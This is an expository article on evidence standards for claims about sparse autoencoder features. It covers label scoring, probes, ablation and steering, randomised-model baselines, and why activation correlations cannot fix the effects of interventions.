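# Evidence standards for calling a sparse autoencoder feature interpretable, action-relevant or a causal mediator

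## Sparse autoencoder features and the three claims made about them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that expresses the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, drawn from the many it has learned. Each direction, together with its activation on a given input, is a feature. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many readable features from a one-layer language model. Three years later, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies.

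Researchers make three claims about sparse autoencoder features. The first is that a feature is interpretable, meaning that a person can understand what it represents. The second is that it is action-relevant, meaning that changing it changes what the model does. The third and most ambitious is that it is a causal mediator, meaning that the model's own computation uses it to produce the output. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a feature when another is false.

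### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers at any one place in the stack are the activations there. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, which is a running total. Each layer takes the current total as input and adds its own output, so the residual stream after layer 12 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of layers 1 to 12. Here, h denotes one such vector of d numbers.

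A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is one number. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time works badly because the same neuron can be active on unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in a classic vision model that is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

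The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not quite, at right angles. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works out the cost in a toy model. Let concept i have the direction wᵢ, of length one, and be present to the degree xᵢ, and let h be the sum of all the xᵢwᵢ. Projecting h onto the direction of concept i then gives

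⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It stays small if few concepts are present at once, because then most of the xⱼ are zero. A single neuron has components along many of these directions, so it activates for unrelated concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its concepts. It adds that methods like the SAE can find readable features where there is no superposition.

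### How an SAE works

The encoder half of an SAE takes the activation h and computes a much longer vector z = f(h), most of whose m entries are zero. In the plainest design f is a linear map followed by a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder half then rebuilds the activation:

h ≈ b + Dz

Here b is a constant offset and D is a matrix with one column per feature. Column dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is that feature's activation on the input in question. Training adjusts f, D and b to make the following quantity small, on average, over the activations that a large body of text produces:

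‖h − b − Df(h)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds h. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature activations, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Designers penalise the sum, and not the number of active features, because the number has zero slope almost everywhere and gives training no direction to follow. They also usually hold every column of D at length one. Otherwise training could halve every zⱼ and double every dⱼ, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. (Some newer designs simply keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each input.)

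An example with two dimensions and three features shows the effect of the penalty. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The point (2.2, 1.6) equals 2.2d₁ + 1.6d₂, which has a penalty of 3.8λ. It also equals d₁ + 2d₃, which has a penalty of 3λ. Both sums reconstruct the point exactly, so the penalty favours the one with d₃.

Real activations do not come out exactly. The encoder is one formula for all inputs, and it misses a little. What it misses is the SAE error term:

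e = h − (b + Dz)

If the true activation is (2.3, 1.5) and the encoder still returns one unit of feature 1 and two of feature 3, the reconstruction error is e = (0.1, −0.1). Later layers of the model receive this error as part of the activation, although no feature accounts for it.

An SAE can reach a low training loss with features that are not the model's own units of computation. Zhao notes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the training activations. He treats SAE features as candidates that still need testing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common distortions. In splitting, one concept is divided among several features. In absorption, a specialised feature also represents a broader property. For example, a Paris feature might also encode that Paris is a city, so that the general city feature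 does not activate on the word "Paris".

### Ablation, steering and patching

Watching when a feature is active cannot establish that it contributes to the output, a point that *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) makes at the outset. For that, an experimenter has to change the feature and run the rest of the model. There are three standard edits:

- Ablation removes the feature's contribution, by setting zⱼ to zero or to its average.
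- Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction dⱼ to the activation, or fixes zⱼ at a chosen value.
- Patching replaces zⱼ on one input with the value it takes on another input.

A careless edit also changes something else. Suppose the experimenter alters z to z′ and feeds b + Dz′ to the next layer in place of h. The error term has now vanished along with whatever the edit removed, and the measured effect mixes the two. In the toy case the next layer would receive (2.2, 1.6) instead of (2.3, 1.5) even if z′ were identical to z. The remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues write as an equation, is to put the error back:

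h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

When only feature j changes, this equals h + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)dⱼ. In the toy case, setting feature 3 to zero gives (1.1, −0.1), whereas the careless version gives (1, 0). An edit that leaves every feature unchanged now returns h exactly.

Even when the error term is kept, the edited activation may be one the model would never produce by itself. This risk is greatest with steering, because the experimenter chooses how large the edit is. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published experiment that steered by adding a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream activation.

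### What each claim requires

The table uses an invented example in which a feature is active on city names and the model is given two sentence openings, "She was born in Lyon," and "She was born in June,". The unedited model gives a country name a probability of 0.62 as the next word after "Lyon," and 0.02 after "June,". All probabilities in the table are for a country name. The model's action in this test is the next word, but in other systems it may be an answer, a tool call or a motor command. A random control applies the same edit to a randomly chosen feature or direction, matched in size or in how often it is active.

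| Claim | Evidence required | The city feature passes | The next claim still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable: the feature has a readable meaning | Coherent top examples, backed by a label test or a probe | The label "names of cities" predicts where the feature is active in new text | Ablation on "Lyon" (0.62 to 0.61) and steering on "June" (0.02 to 0.03) do no more than random controls |
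| Action-relevant: changing the feature changes what the model does | A significant effect on the model's actions compared with random controls | Strong steering on "June" moves 0.02 to 0.50; random directions of the same size reach 0.03 | Ablation on "Lyon" leaves 0.61, and patching the "Lyon" value into "June" gives only 0.03 |
| Causal mediator: the unedited model's computation runs through the feature | Ablation plus steering or patching, replicated across seeds and tasks | Ablation on "Lyon" cuts 0.62 to 0.25, patching into "June" gives 0.40, and both results recur with retrained SAEs and on other tasks | |

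A label is a short description of what a feature responds to. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a known property from activations or features. In this table, a seed is the random starting point of an SAE training run.

A city feature can pass one row's test and fail the next for ordinary reasons. Later layers may get "this is a city" from other features and barely use this one, so it tracks cities without affecting the next word. Or its direction may feed a later computation that only very strong steering triggers. Such steering produces countries, even though the model normally uses a different computation to get from "Lyon" to "France".

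The table's numbers are fictional, but published experiments contain both kinds of failure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports on features that are disproportionately active on examples of some concept. An intervention test, on examples that had played no part in assigning the concepts, supported 45% of the selected features. It supported only 0.5% of matched controls, features from the same model and layer with similar activity but other concepts. So the test is hard to pass by accident, and more than half of the features with good descriptive evidence did not pass it. (They may still have had some effect on the model. They lacked the specific one that the test looked for.)

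Che and Li show the other failure in a feature of Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google. Earlier work had linked the feature to questions about entities the model does not know. On 400 such questions, the published steering raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of what it reaches on its own, raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. Part of this gap arises because the published steering covered every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, while the natural-value edit covered one. When both edits covered one token, a value beyond the natural range raised the share by 12 points and the natural value raised it by 1.5. The remaining gap is still wide enough to show that steering alone cannot establish that a feature is a causal mediator.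 *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, between finding a way to control a concept, which steering does, and claiming that the model represents the concept, which asserts an internal causal variable.

Ablation alone is not enough either, because it can miss a real mediator when other features carry the same information. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a chat model can adopt, relies on steering in both directions and avoids ablation. Requiring both steering and ablation guards against false positives from strong steering and false negatives from redundant features. Some true mediators will still fail this standard, at least until someone ablates the redundant features together.

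A feature can satisfy the claim in a later row without satisfying every earlier one. For example, it can change the model's actions, or even mediate them, without anybody finding a good label for it.

### Where the standard comes from

No single paper sets out these three claims in this wording. The standard is a working rule that combines existing practices. Zhao separates whether a feature has coherent examples from whether editing it has the predicted effect, and asks for both before calling the feature plausibly monosemantic, meaning that it stands for one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* applies much the same routine to vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into motor commands for robots. The researchers inspect the moments when a feature is most active, steer along its direction, and train several SAEs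 from different seeds to see whether common features reappear.

The closest published standard is Che and Li's "empirical contract", which covers four claims: association (the feature tracks a concept), control (steering it changes behaviour), sufficiency (copying its natural value into another input reproduces the behaviour) and use (the model's behaviour depends on it). Association roughly matches "interpretable", control matches "action-relevant", and sufficiency and use together make up "causal mediator". The contract is stricter than the working rule because it tests sufficiency and use only at values the feature takes on natural inputs. The working rule accepts steering alongside ablation, so a mediator claim based on patching deserves more confidence than one based on steering the feature by a large amount. Lamsiyah and colleagues instead grade the evidence for each of four claims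 from weak to stronger.

These terms are not used consistently. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* also uses the term "action-relevant features", but measures how well a linear classifier can separate them in a robot model's activations. By the standard in the table, this is probe evidence, which bears on whether a feature can be read from the activations.

### Monitoring and editing

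Monitoring a model requires a feature that is active when the thing of interest is present and inactive when it is absent. This falls under the interpretable claim, so a feature can be useful for monitoring even if the model does not use it. In Che and Li's audit, for example, the unknown-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.745 on 800 held-out entities, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a companion feature for known entities scored 0.874. Either could contribute to a warning that an answer may be made up, despite the weak results at natural values. Absorption is still a problem for monitoring, because a feature can be inactive when its concept is present. Monitoring for something the model is about to do is harder, because if the feature does not mediate the behaviour, the behaviour can occur while the feature is inactive. For a property known in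 advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe on the original activations, which may make the SAE unnecessary.

Editing needs more evidence. To push a model toward a behaviour, an editor needs to know only that the feature is action-relevant at the dose and on the kinds of input where the edit will run, and that the side effects are tolerable. To stop a behaviour by deleting a feature, the editor has to know that the feature mediates the behaviour and that the model cannot produce the behaviour by another route. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), cited by Che and Li, recovered suppressed behaviour by editing the residual stream while holding the targeted SAE features fixed.

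## Interpretable: testing labels with held-out examples, probes and randomised models

A feature is interpretable if somebody can write a label that predicts where it is active. An SAE has tens of thousands of features or more, so language models now write and check most of the labels. Some checks are much harder to pass than others.

### From top examples to a label

To label a feature, an experimenter usually runs the model and its SAE over a large body of text, records the feature's activation on every token, and keeps the passages where that activation is highest. A language model then reads these passages and writes a label. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages per feature and asked it for short labels such as "math expressions".

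The language model wrote the label to fit those passages, so counting the fit as evidence is circular. Almost any 15 passages have something in common, and a fluent labeller will find it. The passages also show only the feature's strongest activations. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 is active 50,000 times in a text of 500 million tokens, so the top 15 passages cover about 0.03% of its activity and don't show what it responds to the rest of the time.

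*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a plausible label can fail, using a feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B. On Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, this feature is labelled "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A passage about HTML, written to match that label, did not activate the feature. A passage written to match a rival label, which named the Dart programming language and its core library, activated it at 136, above its recorded maximum of 81.

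### Scoring the label on unseen text

A fair test uses passages that the labeller did not see, some in which the feature is active (positives) and some in which it is not (negatives). In detection scoring, a second language model, the judge, reads the label and each passage and predicts whether the feature is active there. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, also use a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether those words fit the label. For a label about American football positions, the marked words "tight end" should pass and the marked words "about" and "men" should not. Fuzzing is the stricter test, as *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes, because the label has to match the words where the feature is active, not just something in the passage.

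Let TP be the number of positives the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of negatives it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

A judge that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. When the test has equal numbers of positives and negatives, balanced accuracy equals the share of correct predictions. SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, uses this share as its label score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also gives the formula for this share but calls it average precision. Other papers report the AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random positive above a random negative.

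Suppose a feature's top 15 passages all mention violins, trumpets or flutes, and the labeller writes "musical instruments". The experimenter then draws ten new passages that activate the feature from each of five ranges of activation strength.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | What the passages mention | Positives the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | Violins, trumpets, flutes | 10 of 10 |
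| 60–80% | Guitars, harmonicas, one paintbrush | 9 of 10 |
| 40–60% | Guitars, paintbrushes | 5 of 10 |
| 20–40% | Tennis rackets, scalpels, a few flutes | 2 of 10 |
| 0–20% | Hammers, pens, one harmonica | 1 of 10 |

The judge also wrongly accepts one of 50 random negatives. With positives from the top band only, recall is 1.00 and balanced accuracy is 0.99. With positives from all five bands, recall falls to 0.54 (27/50) and balanced accuracy to 0.76. The feature seems to respond to things people hold in order to use them, and most strongly to instruments.

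So a label's score depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the positives. *Semantic Regexes* draws 50 positives across ten quantiles of activation, so weak activations are fairly represented. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a study of individual neurons in a specially built model, draws ten active examples with probability proportional to activation strength. If the five bands above were equally common, this sampling would raise the expected recall of "musical instruments" from 0.54 to about 0.74 without any change to the label or the feature.

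The test has some power to distinguish readable neurons from unreadable ones. In *Sparse Transformer*'s version, neurons average 0.565 in an ordinary small transformer, barely above chance, and 0.866 in the model built to be readable. A feature that responds to several unrelated things is hard to label, so it tends to score lower.

### Random negatives and hard negatives

Random negatives are easy to reject because most ordinary text has nothing to do with music, so the judge can dismiss them even if the label is inaccurate. A hard negative is a passage that resembles the positives, or fits the label, but doesn't activate the feature. For the invented feature, passages about pianos and church organs would work, since nobody holds these instruments. If 50 such passages replace the random negatives and the judge accepts 20 of them, precision drops from 27/28, or 0.96, to 27/47, or 0.57, and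 balanced accuracy drops from 0.76 to 0.57. The label wrongly includes pianos and omits rackets, so it is both too broad and too narrow.

Precision on a balanced test also overstates precision in ordinary text, where most features are rarely active. Let π be the share of passages in which the feature is active, R the recall, and F the share of negatives that the judge accepts. Then

precision in ordinary text = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

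With π = 0.001, R = 0.54 and F = 0.02, precision is 0.026. About 97 of every 100 passages the label picked out would be false positives, even though it scored 0.96 on the balanced test. Fifty random negatives are also too few to measure F at this level, because a judge with a 2% error rate would make no mistakes on them more than a third of the time.

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and as moderate if the label predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples. For stronger evidence, they ask for hard negatives, counterexamples and a label that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

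Another way to find counterexamples is to write text from the label and see whether the feature responds, as in the Dart example. For two layers of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues report such a score out of 100. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21 and 28, labels that GPT-5 wrote for the same features scored 39 and 49, and labels from He and colleagues' own labeller scored 46 and 55. They trained that labeller to produce labels whose texts activate the feature, so the measure favours it. The test measures only precision, so text written from a label can activate the feature every time even if the label misses most of the feature's other uses.

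*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that a score based on a written label mixes the quality of the labeller with the interpretability of the feature. A low score can mean a messy feature or a poor label, as the improvement from relabelling illustrates. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling and scoring pipeline dominate the variance in label scores. Scores vary much less when one fixed pipeline is repeated. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's label test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a new evaluation seed each time. The average score was 0.839, and a difference of only 0.016 between two single runs would be enough to be reliable. Label scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when each paper's own numbers are stable.

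### One label for many features

An accurate label may still not identify its feature, because the same label may fit other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 layers.

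McCann also measures the overlap in bits. Picking out one feature from 722 takes about 9.5 bits (log₂ 722). A label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85).

Detection scoring cannot reveal the problem. It uses only the label and the record of where the feature is active, so two features with the same label and the same record get the same score. McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, pits a feature against its nearest neighbours:

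1. Find the k other features whose activity overlaps most with that of feature f.
2. For each neighbour g, draw m pairs of passages, with f but not g active in one passage and g but not f active in the other.
3. Give the judge f's label and ask how likely f is to be active in each passage.
4. Score the share of pairs in which the judge rates f's passage higher.

Suppose f is active on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in news reports. The label "plural nouns" fits both passages of every pair, so the judge can only guess and the label scores about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in mathematical text" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, the test needs 32 pairs per feature. McCann has proposed the test but not yet run it.

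The 82.1% figure probably overstates how often labels confuse unrelated features. Each feature belongs to one layer, and a property such as being plural can persist through many layers, so some repetition across layers is expected. Nearly all of the most common labels in the collection also concern grammatical number or gender, so it is far from a random sample of features. The labels average only about three words, and some of the experts' notes add the missing distinction, for example that a "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra. However, McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more, since language models write them from fewer examples. A feature can share its label and still be interpretable, but a phrase like "the plural-noun feature" may refer to any of a hundred features.

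### Probe support

Probes allow an experimenter to skip the labeller. The experimenter starts with passages that people have already sorted by a known property, such as their language or the profession they describe, and measures how well the feature separates them. The property is now the truth and the feature is the predictor, so precision and recall take on new meanings:

precision = P(property present | feature active)

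recall = P(feature active | property present)

Testing a label on data where the property was defined without looking at the feature avoids circularity. It also makes it possible to measure recall, which falls when the property is present but the feature is inactive. Label tests built around the feature's own activations largely miss those cases.

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied these definitions to a small agent that learns to sort shapes into four buckets under a hidden rule. For each concept, such as "the agent chose bucket 2", they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8. At least one selected feature was active in 78.5% of the decisions that involved a given shape and 100% of those that involved a given bucket. But the groups were less precise than the individual features. When any feature in a group was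 active, the concept was present 72% of the time for shapes and 51% for buckets.

Combining features can lower precision because their correct decisions may overlap more than their errors do. Suppose ten features are each active on 100 decisions, with the same 80 correct ones but a different 20 errors. Each has a precision of 0.8, but together they cover 80 correct decisions and 200 errors, a precision of 0.29. High recall for a group of features therefore means little unless the group's precision is also reported.

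A more common method is the k-sparse probe. The experimenter finds the k features whose average activation differs most between passages with and without the property, trains a simple classifier on those k activations, and tests it on new passages. Setting k = 1 tests a single feature. Chanin found that a version using 113 datasets was the most reliable of the SAEBench scores in the audit. On the Gemma SAE, its accuracy was 0.763 with one feature and 0.800 with five. A difference of 0.004 with one feature, or 0.008 with five, was enough to be reliable across evaluation seeds.

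Chanin also checked probes against known answers, using artificial activations built from 16,384 chosen directions. Across 35 SAEs trained on these activations, one-feature probes tended to be more accurate when the SAE's directions matched the true ones more closely (rank correlation 0.70). This method can't validate label scores, because the artificial directions have no meaning in words. Probe scores can also reach a ceiling. With 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single-direction tasks, although their average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

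### Why the baseline is a probe on the raw activations

An SAE computes its features from the activation h, so any information a probe can extract from the features is already in h. A successful probe on SAE features may therefore be more informative about the model's activations than about the SAE. The natural comparison is a probe trained directly on h with the same labelled passages.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison in three conditions where a short list of meaningful features might be expected to help: little training data, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse in all three than plain logistic regression on the activations. The choice of baseline also matters. Some SAE probes that combined information from a whole passage appeared to have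 an advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added raw-activation probes that could also combine information across tokens.

The score a feature needs depends on the claim. An SAE proposed as a detector has to match or beat the raw probe, but if the claim is only that a feature means "French text", the raw probe's score is a ceiling to compare against. If the raw probe scores 0.95 and the feature alone scores 0.93, the label has strong support. If the feature scores 0.70 instead, the model clearly represents the property but this feature captures only part of it. Without the raw probe, 0.70 could equally mean that the property is hard to read at that layer.

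### How splitting and absorption hide cases

A feature can also score well below the ceiling because the SAE has divided the property among several features. Suppose four features each respond to a different quarter of the passages in French, and none responds to anything else. Each has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.25. A probe on one of them has a balanced accuracy of 0.625, and a probe on all four can reach 1.00. This is splitting, and a large gain from k = 1 to k = 5 is one sign of it. On SAEBench's older set of five datasets, the Gemma SAE goes from 0.722 to 0.852. (Extra features can help for other reasons too.)

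Absorption, which can leave a general city feature inactive on "Paris", is harder to notice. The sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose the word "Paris" produces the activation c + p, where c and p are orthogonal unit vectors representing "city" and "Paris in particular". An SAE with separate features for c and p incurs a penalty of 2λ on this word. An SAE with a single feature along (c + p)/√2 reconstructs the same activation at a strength of √2 and incurs a penalty of only about 1.41λ, so training favours the single feature.

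Suppose that 30 of every 100 city mentions in a text are of Paris or London, and that the features for those two names have absorbed the city direction. The general city feature then responds only to the other 70. Its top examples are all cities and its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.70. Detection scoring with random negatives will almost never catch this, because few random passages mention Paris or London. Hard negatives will catch it, because the judge accepts "Paris" as a city and the feature is inactive there. A probe dataset that includes the common cities will also catch it. The accurate label would be "names of cities other than Paris and London", which a labeller could hardly guess from the top examples.

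### SAEs on randomly initialised models

All these tests compare a label with a feature's activity. None of them asks whether the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put that question by training SAEs on models that had learned little or nothing. They used the Pythia family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five variants:

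- the trained model;
- the model with every weight matrix, including the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never has the same vector twice.

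Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. For 100 features from each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the labels and judged them in the fuzzing test. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and randomised variants overlapped, and only the control was near chance. The randomised variants scored relatively low in the smallest models, but their gap with the trained variants narrowed as the models grew. Training some SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

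A likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network with fixed embeddings still gives each word its own vector. Heap and colleagues write the input as x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of causes, D a matrix of directions and ε a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the sparse causes z are the same, so an SAE can recover z even if the network has learned nothing. The control destroys this structure at the input, which is consistent with its low score. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

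Defenders of SAEs largely accept the result and attribute it to the metric. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE…*, one commenter argues that SAEs on random models still have features that respond to a single token, and that these are the easiest to label because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a judge to apply. Another expects the features of random networks to be much worse, whatever their average score. The thread also quotes a 2023 test in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a random version of their one-layer model. They found many single-token features, as well as features they could not interpret, which responded to seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts.

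Heap and colleagues' examples support the point about single tokens. In the nine features they show from the three randomised variants, the top examples of each centre on one token, such as "papers", "trainers" or "Stark". These features are trivial to describe, but their labels are often poor. The "Stark" feature, for example, is labelled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

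A further measure does separate the trained models from the random ones. Let pₜ be the share of a feature's total activation, over its top examples, that falls on token t. The entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

is zero for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for a feature that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, average entropy rises from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tends to be lower, and it does not rise in the same way. High entropy alone proves nothing, because the control has it too, along with labels that do not work. The combination is informative: only the trained model has features that respond to many different tokens and still have a label that predicts where they are active.

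The defence therefore succeeds for SAEs but not for the average label score. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average fails to show that SAEs have found what trained models learned, not that SAEs miss it. Single-token features can still be interpretable. A feature that responds to the word "papers" has a clear meaning and would pass a fair label test, but it may reflect the text more than anything the model learned to do with it.

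### SAEs with randomised parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
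- In the frozen encoder, the pattern that activates each feature is random. Training sets only the activation threshold and the directions.

The scores are averages over three runs for BatchTopK, a common SAE design, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The causal editing test copies feature values from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks that the model then gives a different country for Paris but the same language.

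| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probe on five features | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |

The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 on the label test, and the soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88. The test used 50 positive examples of varying strength and 50 random negative examples for each of 200 features. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores are not enough to show that features are meaningful.

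The conclusion about the scores is sound, but it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" the trained SAE. The headline figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on the one-feature probe, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on causal editing and labels. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 one-feature probe comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons.

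The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with a target at right angles to the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given target. This rules out an exact match but still allows substantial partial learning. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the one-feature probe score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. These small drops are better evidence for their case, although even this limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a target at right angles to the start.

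The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for the claim that a feature is interpretable, because a label describes when a feature is active, and the other two versions learn that in training. With the frozen encoder's random activation patterns, roughly 30% of features scored above 0.7 on the label test, while trained features averaged 0.90. This difference is real, but a researcher who searched tens of thousands of random patterns would still find thousands of good examples. Some of the frozen-encoder features had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A handful of impressive features picked from a large SAE is therefore weak evidence that training found them. The share of randomly sampled features that pass, compared with the same share for a frozen encoder, is much stronger evidence.

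The same reasoning applies to one-feature probes, because the experimenter chooses the best of 73,728 features for each property. Probes on five features separate trained SAEs from random ones somewhat more clearly at layer 12. The gap to the best baseline ranges from 3.0% to 7.9% across the layers and models tested.

The trained SAEs' lead in explained variance was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons, but explained variance does not measure whether features are meaningful. In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, most of them rare. Four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the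 runs where possible, and report the gap on each score separately.

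## Why activation patterns do not predict the effect of an intervention

Researchers often choose which features to steer or ablate by ranking them only on how closely their activity follows a behaviour. Even when the ranking is accurate, intervening on the top features can have no effect. This problem is older than SAEs. As *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that a probe had found in a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a property could be easy to read from the activations without being important to the task.

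### What natural text leaves open

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, no analysis of activations and outputs alone can determine the effect of an intervention. Its simplest example has an activation made of two numbers that are always equal, H = (X, X), and an output equal to the second number, F = x₂. On natural inputs, the output rises by 1 whenever the first number rises by 1, so a linear probe on the first number has a slope of 1. The probe predicts that adding 1 to the first number will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is 0. If X is 3, the edit turns (3, 3) into (4, 3), and the output stays at 3.

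More data of the same kind would not help, because every natural input lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the functions x₂, x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 are equal. But adding 1 to x₁ changes them by 0, 1 and ½, respectively. More generally, F = cx₁ + (1 − c)x₂ fits the natural data perfectly for any number c, and adding 1 to x₁ changes F by c. A similar problem can arise when an SAE splits one concept between two features that are always active together and later layers use only one of them.

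The general result replaces the line with V, the set of directions that one can build by combining differences between natural activations. Suppose that the average edit, ū, lies at least partly outside V. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to V and a natural activation x₁, and define a second output function:

F′(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

For any natural activation x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero. F and F′ therefore agree on all natural inputs, and every correlation, significance test or probe coefficient is the same for both. But the effect of the edit differs between them by ūᵀζ, which can be any number depending on ζ, so the natural data don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

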